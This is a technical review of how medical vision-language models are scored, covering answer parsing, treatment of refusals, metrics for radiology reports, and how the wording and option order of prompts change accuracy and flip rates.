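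Using token probabilities also has practical difficulties. Many models treat "B" and "B" with a space before it as different tokens, so the program has to count both. Companies might not reveal their models' token probabilities. If the evaluator scores the full text of each option instead of its letter, long options tend to lose, because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens reduces this bias.

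### How to count replies without an answer

Evaluators can count replies without a readable answer as wrong, exclude them, or give them the score expected from a random guess. Let u be the share of such replies, a the accuracy on the remaining ones, and k the number of options:

counted as wrong: (1 − u) × a

excluded: a

random guess: (1 − u) × a + u/k

The next table uses made-up counts for 1,000 questions with four options.

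| Model | Readable answers | Correct | Counted as wrong | Excluded | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 980 | 500 | 50.0% | 51.0% | 50.5% |
| Model 2 | 700 | 410 | 41.0% | 58.6% | 48.5% |
| Model 3 | 160 | 40 | 4.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Model 1 is 9 points ahead of Model 2 if unreadable replies count as wrong, and almost 8 points behind if the evaluator excludes them. Suppose Model 2 declined the 300 hardest questions. If it had answered them and got 90 right, its accuracy on all 1,000 questions would have been 50%, the same as Model 1's, so exclusion would put it ahead only because it avoided difficult cases. Model 3 guesses and usually gets the format wrong. Its accuracy is far below chance if unreadable replies count as wrong, while the other two methods correctly show that it is guessing.

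The random-guess method is the fairest of the three for comparing what models know, because a model gains nothing on average by refusing instead of guessing. It doesn't work for open-ended questions, which have no fixed chance level. It can also hide how often a model fails to give a readable answer. With this method, HuatuoGPT-Vision would score 22.7% on the 3D CT test and MedVLM-R1 26.5%. Both scores look like ordinary guessing, but the program couldn't read an answer in more than 80% of each model's replies.

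Excluding unparsed replies can change a ranking. Yao and colleagues leave them out of their average errors but count them as failures when they report the share of measurements within 10% of the correct value. Among the 17 models they didn't train themselves, MiniMax-M3 has the lowest average error on angles, at 17.9 degrees. But it gave a readable answer to only 48.6% of the questions, and it ranks fifth of the 17 on the share within 10%, which includes every question.

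Evaluators should count refusals separately from formatting errors. If a model writes a clear answer in an unexpected form, the evaluator should improve the parser before applying any of the three rules, but a refusal contains no answer to recover. In a clinic, declining to answer may be better than giving a wrong diagnosis, a difference that is lost when a single accuracy figure counts both as wrong. The reason for a refusal also matters, because a change in the prompt's wording may be enough to cause or prevent it.

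Constrained decoding makes refusal impossible unless the evaluator adds an option for it, and even then models may not use that option well. When Fazla and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the options is correct", accuracy fell sharply, even though the new option was scored as correct, and the models' measured uncertainty barely changed. A model that never refuses on a multiple-choice test may therefore be unable to identify a question with no good answer.

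### Whether following the format is part of the test

Some evaluators would argue, with good reason, that a model should lose marks for ignoring the requested format. Hospital software built to read one letter from a fixed field can't use a paragraph, and the instruction on the 3D CT test was simple enough for Qwen3-VL to follow every time. A reader choosing a model for such software would want to know about format failures.

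But a radiologist would understand "The answer is B" despite the missing colon, and a developer could often fix the problem with a few lines of code. Yao and colleagues similarly distinguish the inability to measure from the inability to follow the output format. Researchers can reasonably count every unparsed reply as wrong if the score is meant to show how well a model works with one particular program, but not if they use it to draw conclusions about how well the model understands images.

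A parse rate for one format is also a poor measure of how well a model follows instructions in general. On the 3D CT test, GLM-4.1V's parse rate was 50.25% for letters and 99.99% for volumes, while Qwen3.5 9B's was 73.15% for letters and 13.40% for volumes. HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B had a parse rate of 0% for volumes. Yet in Yao and colleagues' test, the 34B version put its measurements between the required tags in more than 95% of replies on tumour size, angles and distances. The two versions have different language models, so the smaller one may be worse at following instructions. An error in the test set-up, such as sending the prompt in a form that the model wasn't trained on, could also have caused the 0% parse rate. The raw replies would show which explanation is correct.

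## Scoring image captions and radiology reports

The evaluator scores a generated caption or radiology report by comparing the whole text with one that a person wrote, because there is no option letter to extract. The score depends on the content requested in the prompt, which human text is used as the reference, and how much the metric rewards similar wording.

### The instruction, the reference and the patient's history

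Xu and colleagues test report writing with a short prompt that requests findings and impressions under those headings. The prompt does not include the reason for the examination or an earlier report. Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026), in *Transition-Aware best-of-N sampling for Longitudinal Chest X-ray Reports*, use a stricter zero-shot prompt that also requires concise, professional language and no disclaimers. A general model that tends to add explanations should score better with the stricter prompt, because most metrics penalise extra words.

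A limit on output length can cut off the impression, which comes last. In one example from Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL describes the lungs and heart, then writes another 210 tokens on the mediastinum, diaphragm, bones and other structures. A 256-token limit would probably have stopped it before its conclusion.

The reference can be the findings section, the impression section or both. Gulluk and colleagues scored the two sections of the same generated reports separately, and the average ROUGE-L (a measure of word overlap, defined below) was 0.191 for findings and 0.126 for impressions. The *MedGemma Technical Report* lists RadGraph F1 scores of 34.6 for MAIRA-2, a specialised X-ray model, and 29.5 for the pretrained version of MedGemma 4B. But MAIRA-2 wrote only the findings, while MedGemma wrote both sections. The MedGemma team also warns that the listed results come from test sets with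 different exclusions.

Radiologists usually compare an X-ray with earlier ones, so reference reports contain phrases such as "unchanged since the prior study". A model that receives one image can only guess whether anything has changed. *PaliGemma 2* (2024), which further trains a general model on X-ray reports, uses Gemini 1.5 Pro to delete mentions of earlier X-rays from the reports. Removing them is fairer to the model, but scores against edited references aren't comparable with scores against the originals.

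Captioning tests work the same way with shorter texts. For example, in *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 500 images from ROCOv2, a collection of radiology images with captions from published papers. Such captions may mention a patient's age or final diagnosis, which a model may not be able to tell from the image alone.

### What the metrics count

Three common metrics measure word overlap. As before, a is the number of words in the model's text and r is the number in the reference.

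BLEU is based on n-grams, which are sequences of n words. Let pₙ be the share of the model's n-grams that also occur in the reference, where repeats count only as often as the reference contains them. Then:

BLEU-4 = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B penalises short texts. It equals exp(1 − r/a) if the model's text is shorter than the reference, and 1 otherwise.

ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words, the F1 version is 2L/(a + r).

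CIDEr weights each n-gram by its rarity in the dataset's references, then computes the cosine similarity between the weighted counts of the generated text and the reference. The score isn't a percentage, and some of Xu and colleagues' CIDEr scores exceed 180.

Clinical metrics try to compare the medical content instead.

| Metric | How the program computes it |
|---|---|
| RadGraph F1 | Extracts anatomical structures and findings from both reports, marks findings as present or absent, and computes F1 over the matches |
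| RaTEScore | Extracts medical terms and compares them by vector similarity, so that synonyms can match |
| CheXbert F1 | Labels both reports for 14 chest conditions and computes F1 over the labels |
| SembScore | Computes the cosine similarity between the two reports' vectors of CheXbert labels |
| RadCliQ-v1 | Combines BLEU, BERTScore, SembScore and RadGraph F1 to predict how many errors a radiologist would find; lower is better |
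| GREEN | Has a language model count matching findings and clinically significant errors, then divides the matches by the matches plus the errors |

"RadGraph F1" can refer to more than one scoring rule. *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (2025) describes a version that requires both the terms and the relations between them to be correct, and a looser one that requires the term and its type to be correct and the term to have at least one relation.

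RadGraph also depends on local reporting habits. In *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini*, Yang and colleagues did not use it on reports from an Indian hospital, because RadGraph was trained on US-style reports and could not handle the Indian format.

### Dropping the word "no"

Suppose the reference is "The heart is normal in size. There is no pneumothorax." One model's report omits "no", and another's gives the right findings in fewer words. The scores in the table don't take capitals or punctuation into account. Their calculation assumes that RadGraph extracts four terms (heart, size, normal and pneumothorax) without scoring relations, and that GREEN's language model counts correctly.

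| Model's report | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | RadGraph F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The heart is normal in size. There is pneumothorax. | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Heart size is normal. No pneumothorax. | 0 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first report omits "no" and so wrongly describes a collapsed lung, yet it has the reference's other nine words in the right order. The second report is correct, but its BLEU-4 score is zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. The missing word itself would barely affect the CIDEr score, since "no" occurs in almost every radiology report and therefore has almost no weight.

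The clinical metrics rank these two reports correctly, but they can fail when an error concerns change over time. *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* (2026) compares faithful paraphrases of a source report with versions that contain errors about change. Metrics based on matching medical terms, including RaTEScore, almost always gave a higher score to the version with the error. A likely reason is that writing "larger" instead of "smaller" leaves every medical term in place, while a paraphrase replaces some of them.

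Metrics based on labels don't measure anything outside their list of labels. *LaB-RAG* (2024) gives an example of two generated reports that both have a CheXbert F1 of 1.0, because they match the radiologist on an enlarged heart and a support device. Their RadGraph F1 scores are only 0.48 and 0.63, and both reports contain substantial errors.

### Lingshu's report-writing results

Xu and colleagues tested report writing on three chest X-ray datasets, including MIMIC-CXR. The table shows some of their MIMIC-CXR results, multiplied by 100. They invert RadCliQ so that higher is better in every column.

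| Model | ROUGE-L | CIDEr | RaTEScore | SembScore | Inverted RadCliQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.1 | 63.7 | 47.0 | 18.4 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 15.7 | 50.2 | 47.5 | 17.1 | 45.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 22.9 | 66.2 | 48.2 | 21.5 | 55.1 |
| InternVL3-38B | 22.8 | 64.6 | 47.9 | 18.1 | 47.2 |
| MedGemma 4B | 25.6 | 81.0 | 52.4 | 29.2 | 62.9 |
| Lingshu-7B | 30.8 | 109.4 | 52.1 | 30.0 | 69.2 |
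| Lingshu-32B | 28.8 | 96.4 | 50.8 | 30.1 | 67.1 |

Qwen2.5-VL-32B scores far lower than the 7B version on ROUGE-L but slightly higher on RaTEScore. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models sometimes score lower because they write more elaborate and varied descriptions, which the metrics don't capture well.

A difference in style alone would lower word overlap but leave clinical content unchanged. The Qwen2.5-VL results fit this fairly well. The 32B version scores 7.0 to 8.4 points lower on ROUGE-L on the three datasets and 0.5 to 2.9 points higher on RaTEScore. Its SembScore is lower on MIMIC-CXR but higher on the other two. Its inverted RadCliQ is lower on all three, but RadCliQ includes BLEU and BERTScore, so it partly measures wording too.

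Length alone could produce a gap of this size. If the reference has 50 words, a 50-word report that shares 12 of them in the same order has a ROUGE-L of 0.24. A 150-word report that shares 16 has a ROUGE-L of 0.16, although it covers more of the reference.

The explanation doesn't fit the other two families. InternVL3-38B has almost the same ROUGE-L as InternVL3-8B, but its SembScore is 3.4 points lower, so its findings seem to match the reference reports less well even though its wording is about as close. Lingshu-32B scores lower than Lingshu-7B on both ROUGE-L and RaTEScore. Style is unlikely to be the cause, because the developers trained both sizes on reports from all three datasets.

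Training on the same datasets may have raised Lingshu's scores, as it may have on SLAKE and PathVQA. On IU-Xray, another of the three datasets, Lingshu-7B leads MedGemma by 10.4 points on ROUGE-L (41.2 against 30.8) but by only 0.6 on RaTEScore (57.6 against 57.0). Much of its lead may come from learning how IU-Xray's reports are phrased.

Xu and colleagues also had two radiologists rate reports on 50 cases without knowing which model wrote them. Lingshu scored higher than GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL on all six criteria, including safety and completeness. Their ratings are better evidence of clinical quality than ROUGE-L, though a report in a radiologist's usual style may also look more professional to a radiologist. The radiologists did not compare the two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, so their ratings don't show whether the larger one was marked down for style.

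### How far a request for the reference's style moves the score

None of the published results discussed here test Qwen2.5-VL-32B with a style prompt on MIMIC-CXR, but *SDR* (Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues, 2026) tests something similar with other models. It compares a zero-shot prompt with a five-example prompt on chest X-rays from ReXGradient, a public dataset. The five-example prompt contains five randomly chosen reports from the training data and an instruction to match their "writing style, tone, and structure". The table shows scores for the findings section, multiplied by 100, when the program picks one of each model's reports at random.

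| Model | ROUGE-L, zero-shot → examples | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small | 16.8 → 24.0 | 5.3 → 15.5 | 52.2 → 71.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19.4 → 22.8 | 10.5 → 13.2 | 64.4 → 64.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22.8 → 26.6 | 11.2 → 16.9 | 70.2 → 69.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.6 → 25.0 | 8.1 → 16.7 | 69.5 → 69.9 |

Adding examples to the prompt raises ROUGE-L by 3.4 to 7.4 points. The largest rise is nearly as big as the 8.4-point gap between the two Qwen models. GPT-4o mini trails Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on ROUGE-L with the zero-shot prompt but overtakes it when examples are added, while its lead on CheXbert F1 stays at 5.1 points.

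RadGraph F1 rises for all four models and doubles for GPT-4o mini, but CheXbert F1 hardly changes for three of the four, so the examples seem to have changed the wording much more than the diagnoses. A large gain in RadGraph F1, a "clinical" metric, can therefore come mostly from using the references' terms.

Mistral-Small's CheXbert F1, by contrast, rises by 18.9 points. The model may have learned from the examples which findings radiologists usually mention and how often an X-ray is normal. In the sample prompt from Gulluk and colleagues' study of follow-up X-rays, two of the five examples have identical findings sections describing a normal chest. A model that copies this text will match many reference reports while making little use of the image.

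The effect was smaller in that study of follow-up X-rays, where the examples raised ROUGE-L by 1.3 to 2.9 points for three models. Based on the two experiments, style examples can probably change ROUGE-L by 1 to 7 points. They also make the test few-shot, and neither experiment measures the effect of a style instruction without examples. The closest evidence comes from *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a study of zero-shot reports on spine MRI. Changes to the input, including prompt length, moved BLEU by at most 3.7 points. They did not improve scores consistently, and gains on one metric came with losses on another.

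An earlier report on the same patient can help even more than examples. When Gulluk and colleagues supplied one, Mistral-Small's RadGraph F1 for findings rose from 5.2 to 12.9, and the three models ended up within 0.3 points of each other. Some of this gain is legitimate, since radiologists use earlier reports too, but a model can also score well by repeating old findings. *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* includes a baseline that copies the previous report without using the new scan. On one metric, this baseline had the highest score on data from outside the study's main source.

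### Agreement with radiologists

In *CTest-Metric*, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) tested eight metrics on chest CT reports from seven models. Clinical experts rated 175 of the reports, the 25 per model on which the metrics disagreed most. The Spearman correlation with the experts' ratings, which compares rankings and is 1 when they are identical, was 0.70 for GREEN and 0.53 for RadGraph F1. BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and METEOR, another word-overlap metric, reached only 0.26 to 0.35. Because the sample contains only contentious cases, the correlations may differ on ordinary reports.

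Sharma and colleagues also had a language model reword the generated reports without changing their meaning. Scores on the four text-similarity metrics fell by 1% to 49%, depending on the metric and model. Changes in RadGraph F1 ranged from −42% to +69%, while GREEN was among the most stable metrics. When the language model inserted several factual errors into correct reports, BERTScore fell by only 0.02, compared with 0.40 for RadGraph F1 and 0.61 for GREEN. Nobody independently checked the edited reports, so some edits may not have worked as intended.

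A single inserted error lowered GREEN by only 0.08. Its formula gives roughly the same drop for a report with 11 correct findings and one error (11/12 = 0.92). GREEN separates significant errors from insignificant ones, but it weights all significant errors equally, whether a missed small nodule or a falsely reported pneumothorax.

General LLM judges can also grade longer outputs, though less reliably than they grade short answers. *MedGEN-Bench* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses Lingshu-32B to grade outputs on 6,422 tasks from 1 to 5. The tasks include open-ended questions, image editing, and outputs that combine text and images. Three clinicians graded 1,000 of the cases for comparison.

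| What the judge graded | Average difference from clinicians, in points | Spearman correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.95 | 0.611 | 0.595 |
| Accuracy of clinical findings | 1.19 | 0.505 | 0.484 |
| Invented or missing content | 1.21 | 0.541 | 0.478 |

Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Yang and colleagues call the overall agreement moderate. Agreement is weaker on clinical findings and invented content, which matter most in a radiology report. But the two radiologists who rated Lingshu's outputs for Xu and colleagues agreed only a little more, with an average weighted kappa of 0.64 compared with the judge's 0.595, although they were rating different material. The MedGEN-Bench audit mixes text with edited images, so it doesn't show how well the judge would do on reports alone.

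On MedGEN-Bench's open-ended questions, the judge and the text metrics rank models differently. HuatuoGPT-Vision has the highest BLEU and BERTScore, but the judge grades it 3.61, below three general models at 3.70 to 4.04. RadFM, an older medical model, has a BERTScore only 1.7 points below HuatuoGPT-Vision's but a grade of 1.89. The judge's top model, Qwen3-VL, may have an unfair advantage, because Yang and colleagues used it to help write the benchmark's text and because the judge is also a Qwen model.

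The judge's average grade on these questions rises by 0.33 points when it is given only the image, the question and the answer, without a reference, probably because it accepts some plausible answers that the reference contradicts.

Another approach is to test whether a report contains the information a clinician needs. In *ReportQA* (2026), a language model answers a set of clinical questions using only the generated report. The resulting score agrees better with radiologists than existing metrics do. In the same tests, models were strongly biased towards negative findings. This bias can raise word-overlap scores when most of the reference report describes normal anatomy.

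### What a zero-shot caption score can support

A caption or report score can show that one model's text is closer to a particular set of references than another's, if both models had the same prompt, length limit, patient history and test images. Even then, a gap of a few points in ROUGE-L or RadGraph F1 may come from differences in phrasing.

A high BLEU score is weak evidence that a model examined the image carefully. Cui and colleagues added blur, noise and other defects to the images in their captioning test, and BLEU fell by less than 0.025 for every type of defect. On a separate question-answering test, similar damage reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 36.1 points, from 67.0%. Cui and colleagues suggest that captions depend on broad features that survive the damage. Alternatively, the captions may have got worse without BLEU detecting it, since standard phrases earn points whether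 or not the caption is accurate. Scoring the same captions with a clinical metric would help to distinguish these explanations.

A RadGraph F1 score is not the percentage of reports that are correct. Med-Gemini's RadGraph F1 on MIMIC-CXR is 24.4%, yet human evaluators judged 43% of its reports on abnormal X-rays to be at least as good as the original radiologist's. To claim that a model's reports are clinically accurate, researchers need radiologists to count the errors in a sample, listing missed and invented findings separately.

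## How the wording of a prompt changes accuracy and answers

Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's score or answers when an evaluator rewords the prompt but keeps its meaning. One measure is the spread of accuracy, which is the gap between the model's highest and lowest accuracy across a set of prompts. Another is the flip rate, which is the share of questions on which a paraphrase changes the model's answer. The flip rate can be high even when the spread is small, because a paraphrase can make some right answers wrong while correcting just as many wrong ones.

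### Stable accuracy with unstable answers

Suppose a model answers ten yes/no questions about X-rays, first with one prompt and then with a paraphrase of it.

| Question | Correct answer | First prompt | Paraphrase | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Right to wrong |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Wrong to right |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
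| 6 | No | No | No | |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | Right to wrong |
| 8 | No | Yes | No | Wrong to right |
| 9 | No | No | No | |
| 10 | No | No | No | |

The model gets seven of ten answers right with each prompt, so its accuracy is 70% both times and the spread is zero. But four of the answers change between prompts, a flip rate of 40%.

Let g be the share of questions whose answer goes from wrong to right, and l the share whose answer goes from right to wrong. For yes/no questions:

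change in accuracy = g − l

flip rate = g + l

Here g and l are both 0.2. The change in accuracy only sets a minimum for the flip rate. On multiple-choice questions, a switch from one wrong option to another also counts as a flip but doesn't affect accuracy.

Rewording a question can change a model's answers without measurably changing its accuracy. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave four models, one of them text-only, multiple-choice questions about microscope slides. Paraphrasing changed 8% to 23% of the answers, but the change in accuracy was indistinguishable from zero for every model. A table of accuracy scores would not show that a pathologist who asked the same question in two ways could get two different diagnoses.

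Without greedy decoding, some answers change even when the prompt stays the same, so the evaluator has to rerun the original prompt to see how much of the change after rewording is noise. In *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests for language models, the general-purpose model Grok 4's score on one small dataset varied more when the answer options changed order than when the same prompt was rerun.

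### Six prompts for the same images

In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) tested two general models and their medical counterparts, LLaVA 1.6 with LLaVA-Med (both 7B) and Gemma 3 with MedGemma (both 4B). The four tasks were to find tumours on brain MRI, pneumonia on chest X-rays, melanoma in magnified photographs of the skin, and invasive ductal carcinoma (a breast cancer) in tissue images. Each task used 50 images with the disease and 50 without.

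The researchers asked about each image in six ways. The first two prompts listed the disease and its absence as options A and B, in opposite orders. The third and fourth were "Is this image normal?" and "Is this image abnormal?" The fifth was a direct question about whether the image contained the disease, and the sixth added a list of signs to look for. They ran every prompt with and without the instruction "Answer in one word", which produced 19,200 replies. The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain the differences.

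GPT-5.1 sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and refused. It counted a reply as refused if the tested model declined to answer or its answer was too ambiguous. The table shows the results for pneumonia with the one-word instruction. Each prompt covers 100 images, so the percentages are also counts.

| Prompt | Gemma: correct | Gemma: refused | MedGemma: correct | LLaVA: correct | LLaVA-Med: correct |
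|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A) Pneumonia B) No Pneumonia | 56 | 6 | 56 | 50 | 50 |
| A) No Pneumonia B) Pneumonia | 52 | 1 | 75 | 60 | 50 |
| Is this image normal? | 56 | 0 | 70 | 55 | 50 |
| Is this image abnormal? | 51 | 10 | 68 | 50 | 50 |
| Does this image contain pneumonia? (with signs) | 41 | 45 | 76 | 55 | 50 |
| Does this image contain pneumonia? | 15 | 84 | 72 | 64 | 50 |

Accuracy varied across prompts by 41 percentage points for Gemma, 20 for MedGemma and 14 for LLaVA. MedGemma scored 56% on the first prompt and between 68% and 76% on the other five. Reversing the order of the two options raised its accuracy from 56% to 75%. Gemma scored low on the direct question because it refused to answer 84% of the time. Of the 16 answers it gave, 15 were correct.

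LLaVA-Med was 50% correct on every prompt, so its accuracy had zero spread, but it was the least consistent of the four models. Its F1 was 0 with both multiple-choice prompts and 67 with the other four prompts, which means it answered "no pneumonia" for every X-ray when given options and reported disease for every X-ray without them. Switching from options to a direct question therefore changed its answer on all 100 X-rays.

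Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity reported for language models comes from how evaluators score answers. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that rigid answer matching and scoring by token probabilities often missed correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. This is a good reason to distrust large differences between prompts when a strict parser scored the answers. Strict scoring is unlikely to explain the pneumonia results, because GPT-5.1 read every reply and could accept different phrasings. It also cannot explain why LLaVA-Med gave the same verdict for every image.

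### Option position

With the one-word instruction, MedGemma chose the disease more often in all four tasks when the disease was option B. These counts are calculated from the accuracy and F1 figures that McLaughlin and colleagues report, which determine them exactly or to within a few images.

| Task | Chose the disease when it was option A | Chose the disease when it was option B | Correct, disease as A | Correct, disease as B |
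|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 6 | 25 | 56 | 75 |
| Brain tumour | About 50 | About 70 | 90 | 78 |
| Melanoma | 15 | 26 | 61 | 62 |
| Breast carcinoma | 0 | 30 | 50 | 52 |

MedGemma seems to favour option B, and listing the disease there affects accuracy differently depending on the task. The model missed most cases of pneumonia, so choosing the disease more often raised accuracy. It was already finding most brain tumours, so the same shift produced false alarms and lowered accuracy by 12 points. On breast carcinoma, accuracy rose by only 2 points, although at least 30 of the 100 answers changed. An evaluator who compared accuracies alone would conclude that option order mattered for only two of the four tasks.

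The same bias toward B would raise accuracy on a test whose correct answer is often B, as in PMC-VQA. The bias also depends on the rest of the prompt. Without the one-word instruction, MedGemma's accuracy on pneumonia was 63% with one answer order and 62% with the other.

This experiment can't separate a preference for the letter B from a preference for whatever comes last. Printing the options in the order D, C, B, A can separate the two. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes such a test with photographs of birds. The small general model Qwen2.5-VL-3B favoured the letter A on easy questions and the first position on hard ones, and its bias grew as the task became harder. Option order is therefore likely to matter most on medical questions that a model can barely answer.

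Option order also affects larger and newer models. Zhang (2026), in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, reversed the option list for seven general VLMs. This changed 30% to 45% of their answers on MMMU, the exam benchmark whose health subjects make up MMMU-Medical, and 3.5% to 36% on the other datasets. *Medmarks* also reports that option order affects even the best models' scores on medical multiple-choice tests, though it tends to affect smaller models more.

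By contrast, shuffling the options in *VMMU* (2025), a benchmark of questions in Vietnamese, changed accuracy by only 0.33% and left the ranking of the models unchanged. This suggests that the scores are stable, but individual answers could still have changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

One remedy is to ask each question several times, with the options reordered so that each appears in every position, and average the probabilities the model gives each option. Zhang found that this reduced flips in all the full-size comparisons but improved accuracy only for some model families. The method also multiplies the number of model runs by the number of options and requires access to token probabilities.

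### Yes/no framing

Yes/no questions have a similar problem. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a study of text models, points out that a single answer combines the verdict, the word "yes" or "no", and that word's position in the prompt. A model that says "yes" too often may be too ready to accept the claim, or may prefer the word "yes" or the option printed first.

A model that judges the image should give opposite answers to "Is this image normal?" and "Is this image abnormal?", but LLaVA often didn't. Judging by its accuracy and F1 with the one-word instruction, it answered "no" to the first question for 45 of the 100 chest X-rays, but "yes" to the second for only 4. Its verdict therefore changed for at least 41 images, although its accuracy fell by just 5 points.

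LLaVA-Med, by contrast, called every X-ray abnormal with both questions, so its problem there was a fixed verdict rather than a preference for one word. Asking both questions distinguishes these two faults but does not show whether the answers are correct, so evaluators also need to measure accuracy.

No single correction fits every model, because some answer "yes" too often and others answer "no" too often. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports this for text models and recommends computing accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and questions whose correct answer is "no", then reporting the lower figure. If a model is right on 95% of the first group and 35% of the second, the 65% average hides its bias towards "yes", but the lower figure reveals it.

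### One-word answers and refusals

McLaughlin and colleagues report that adding "Answer in one word" to the prompt raised MedGemma's correct answers from 36% to 68% and cut its refusals from 38% to 1%, averaged over the four tasks. LLaVA's correct answers rose from 17% to 58%, and its refusals fell from 72% to 0%. Gemma's average for correct answers stayed at 45%, and LLaVA-Med's rose from 47% to 52%.

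The paper's averages for MedGemma don't match its per-task results, which give 44% without the instruction and 64% with it. The table below uses the per-task results, averaged over the six prompts.

| Task | Correct without the instruction (%) | Refused (%) | Correct among the answers given (%) | Correct with the instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour | 76 | 8 | 83 | 79 |
| Pneumonia | 43 | 27 | 59 | 70 |
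| Melanoma | 32 | 53 | 67 | 58 |
| Breast carcinoma | 24 | 55 | 53 | 51 |
| All four | 44 | 36 | 68 | 64 |

The discrepancy affects the interpretation. With the headline averages, MedGemma is right on 57% of the questions it answers without the instruction and 68% with it, so the instruction seems to make its answers better. With the results for each task, the figure falls slightly, from 68% to 64%. The instruction then mainly makes MedGemma answer more often. Pneumonia is the only task on which its answers also became more accurate. (Choosing how to count refusals is a separate decision, which can change the size of the gain.)

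The effect on refusals also differs between models and between nearly identical prompts. The next table shows refusal rates when the researchers asked directly about pneumonia.

| Model | One word, direct question | One word, with signs | No length instruction, direct question | No length instruction, with signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 84 | 45 | 0 | 1 |
| MedGemma | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| LLaVA | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
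| LLaVA-Med | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the direct question, the one-word instruction almost eliminated MedGemma's refusals but caused most of Gemma's. Gemma may have answered with a word such as "possibly", which GPT-5.1 would count as ambiguous. Without the instruction, Gemma never refused, but its accuracy of 50% and F1 of 67 show that it said "yes" to every X-ray, so removing the refusals did not make it better at finding pneumonia.

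When the prompt had no length instruction, adding the list of signs cut MedGemma's refusals from 100% to 0%. The list includes consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) and other typical features, so it adds information as well as changing the wording. But it contains no instruction about whether the model may answer, so it's unclear why adding it would stop the refusals.

An evaluator who tried only one of these prompts could have reported MedGemma's accuracy on pneumonia as anywhere from 0% to 76%. Most of the low scores would reflect how often the model refused to answer.

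### Having GPT-5.1 diagnose from a description

A model might express knowledge in a longer text that it leaves out of a short answer. To test this, McLaughlin and colleagues asked each model to describe the image in detail for a physician, either in general terms or to help diagnose a named disease. GPT-5.1 then decided from the description alone whether the disease was present, and never refused to do so.

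On pneumonia, F1 rose from 54 to 65 for Gemma and from 59 to 64 for MedGemma. On melanoma, Gemma's F1 rose from 42 to 65. MedGemma's F1 on brain tumours rose only from 83 to 84, and all models stayed near chance on breast carcinoma. The researchers conclude that descriptions recover part of the diagnostic information that direct questions suppress.

Some of this gain may come from removing refusals. On these balanced sets, always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 67, so scores of 64 and 65 aren't good evidence that the descriptions contain useful findings. The wording of the prompts to GPT-5.1 also varied. One asked about "disease" instead of pneumonia, and another about "malignancy" instead of a brain tumour, although many brain tumours are benign. The test therefore depends on two choices of wording instead of one, the request for a description and the question to GPT-5.1.

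### PSF-Med and the flip rate of medical models

Six prompts and 100 images per task can reveal large effects, but they are too few to measure how often ordinary rewording changes an answer. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) uses a much larger test built from yes/no questions about chest X-rays. GPT-4 wrote three to five paraphrases of each question. A program then kept those whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.90 with the original's, unless they reversed the question, such as "Is X absent?" for "Is there X?"

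The paper uses two versions of the test. The larger has 26,850 questions and 92,856 paraphrases from three datasets, and an LLM judge filtered the paraphrases further. Nine models were tested on it, with flip rates from 3% to 37%. Most of the detailed results come from the smaller version, which has 19,748 questions from two datasets. Six models were tested on that version, with flip rates from 8% to 58%. The highest rate may be lower in the larger version because the judge removed paraphrases that changed the meaning, but the two versions also differ in models and datasets.

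The table shows the flip rates for the smaller version. PadChest contains X-rays from a Spanish hospital. The last three models specialise in radiology.

| Model | Flip rate on PadChest (%) | Flip rate on MIMIC-CXR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 9.9 | 8.1 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 26.8 | 9.3 |
| MedGemma 4B | 42.4 | 15.6 |
| CheXagent | 29.2 | 32.6 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 58.2 | 35.9 |
| RadFM | 58.0 | 55.1 |

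MedGemma 4B is about twice as stable as CheXagent on MIMIC-CXR but less stable than CheXagent on PadChest. A flip rate (how often rewording a question changes the answer) measured at one hospital may therefore not hold at another. Within the MedGemma family, the larger model is the most stable, and version 1.5 is more stable than the original. The best models in late 2026 are much larger than any of these and could be more stable.

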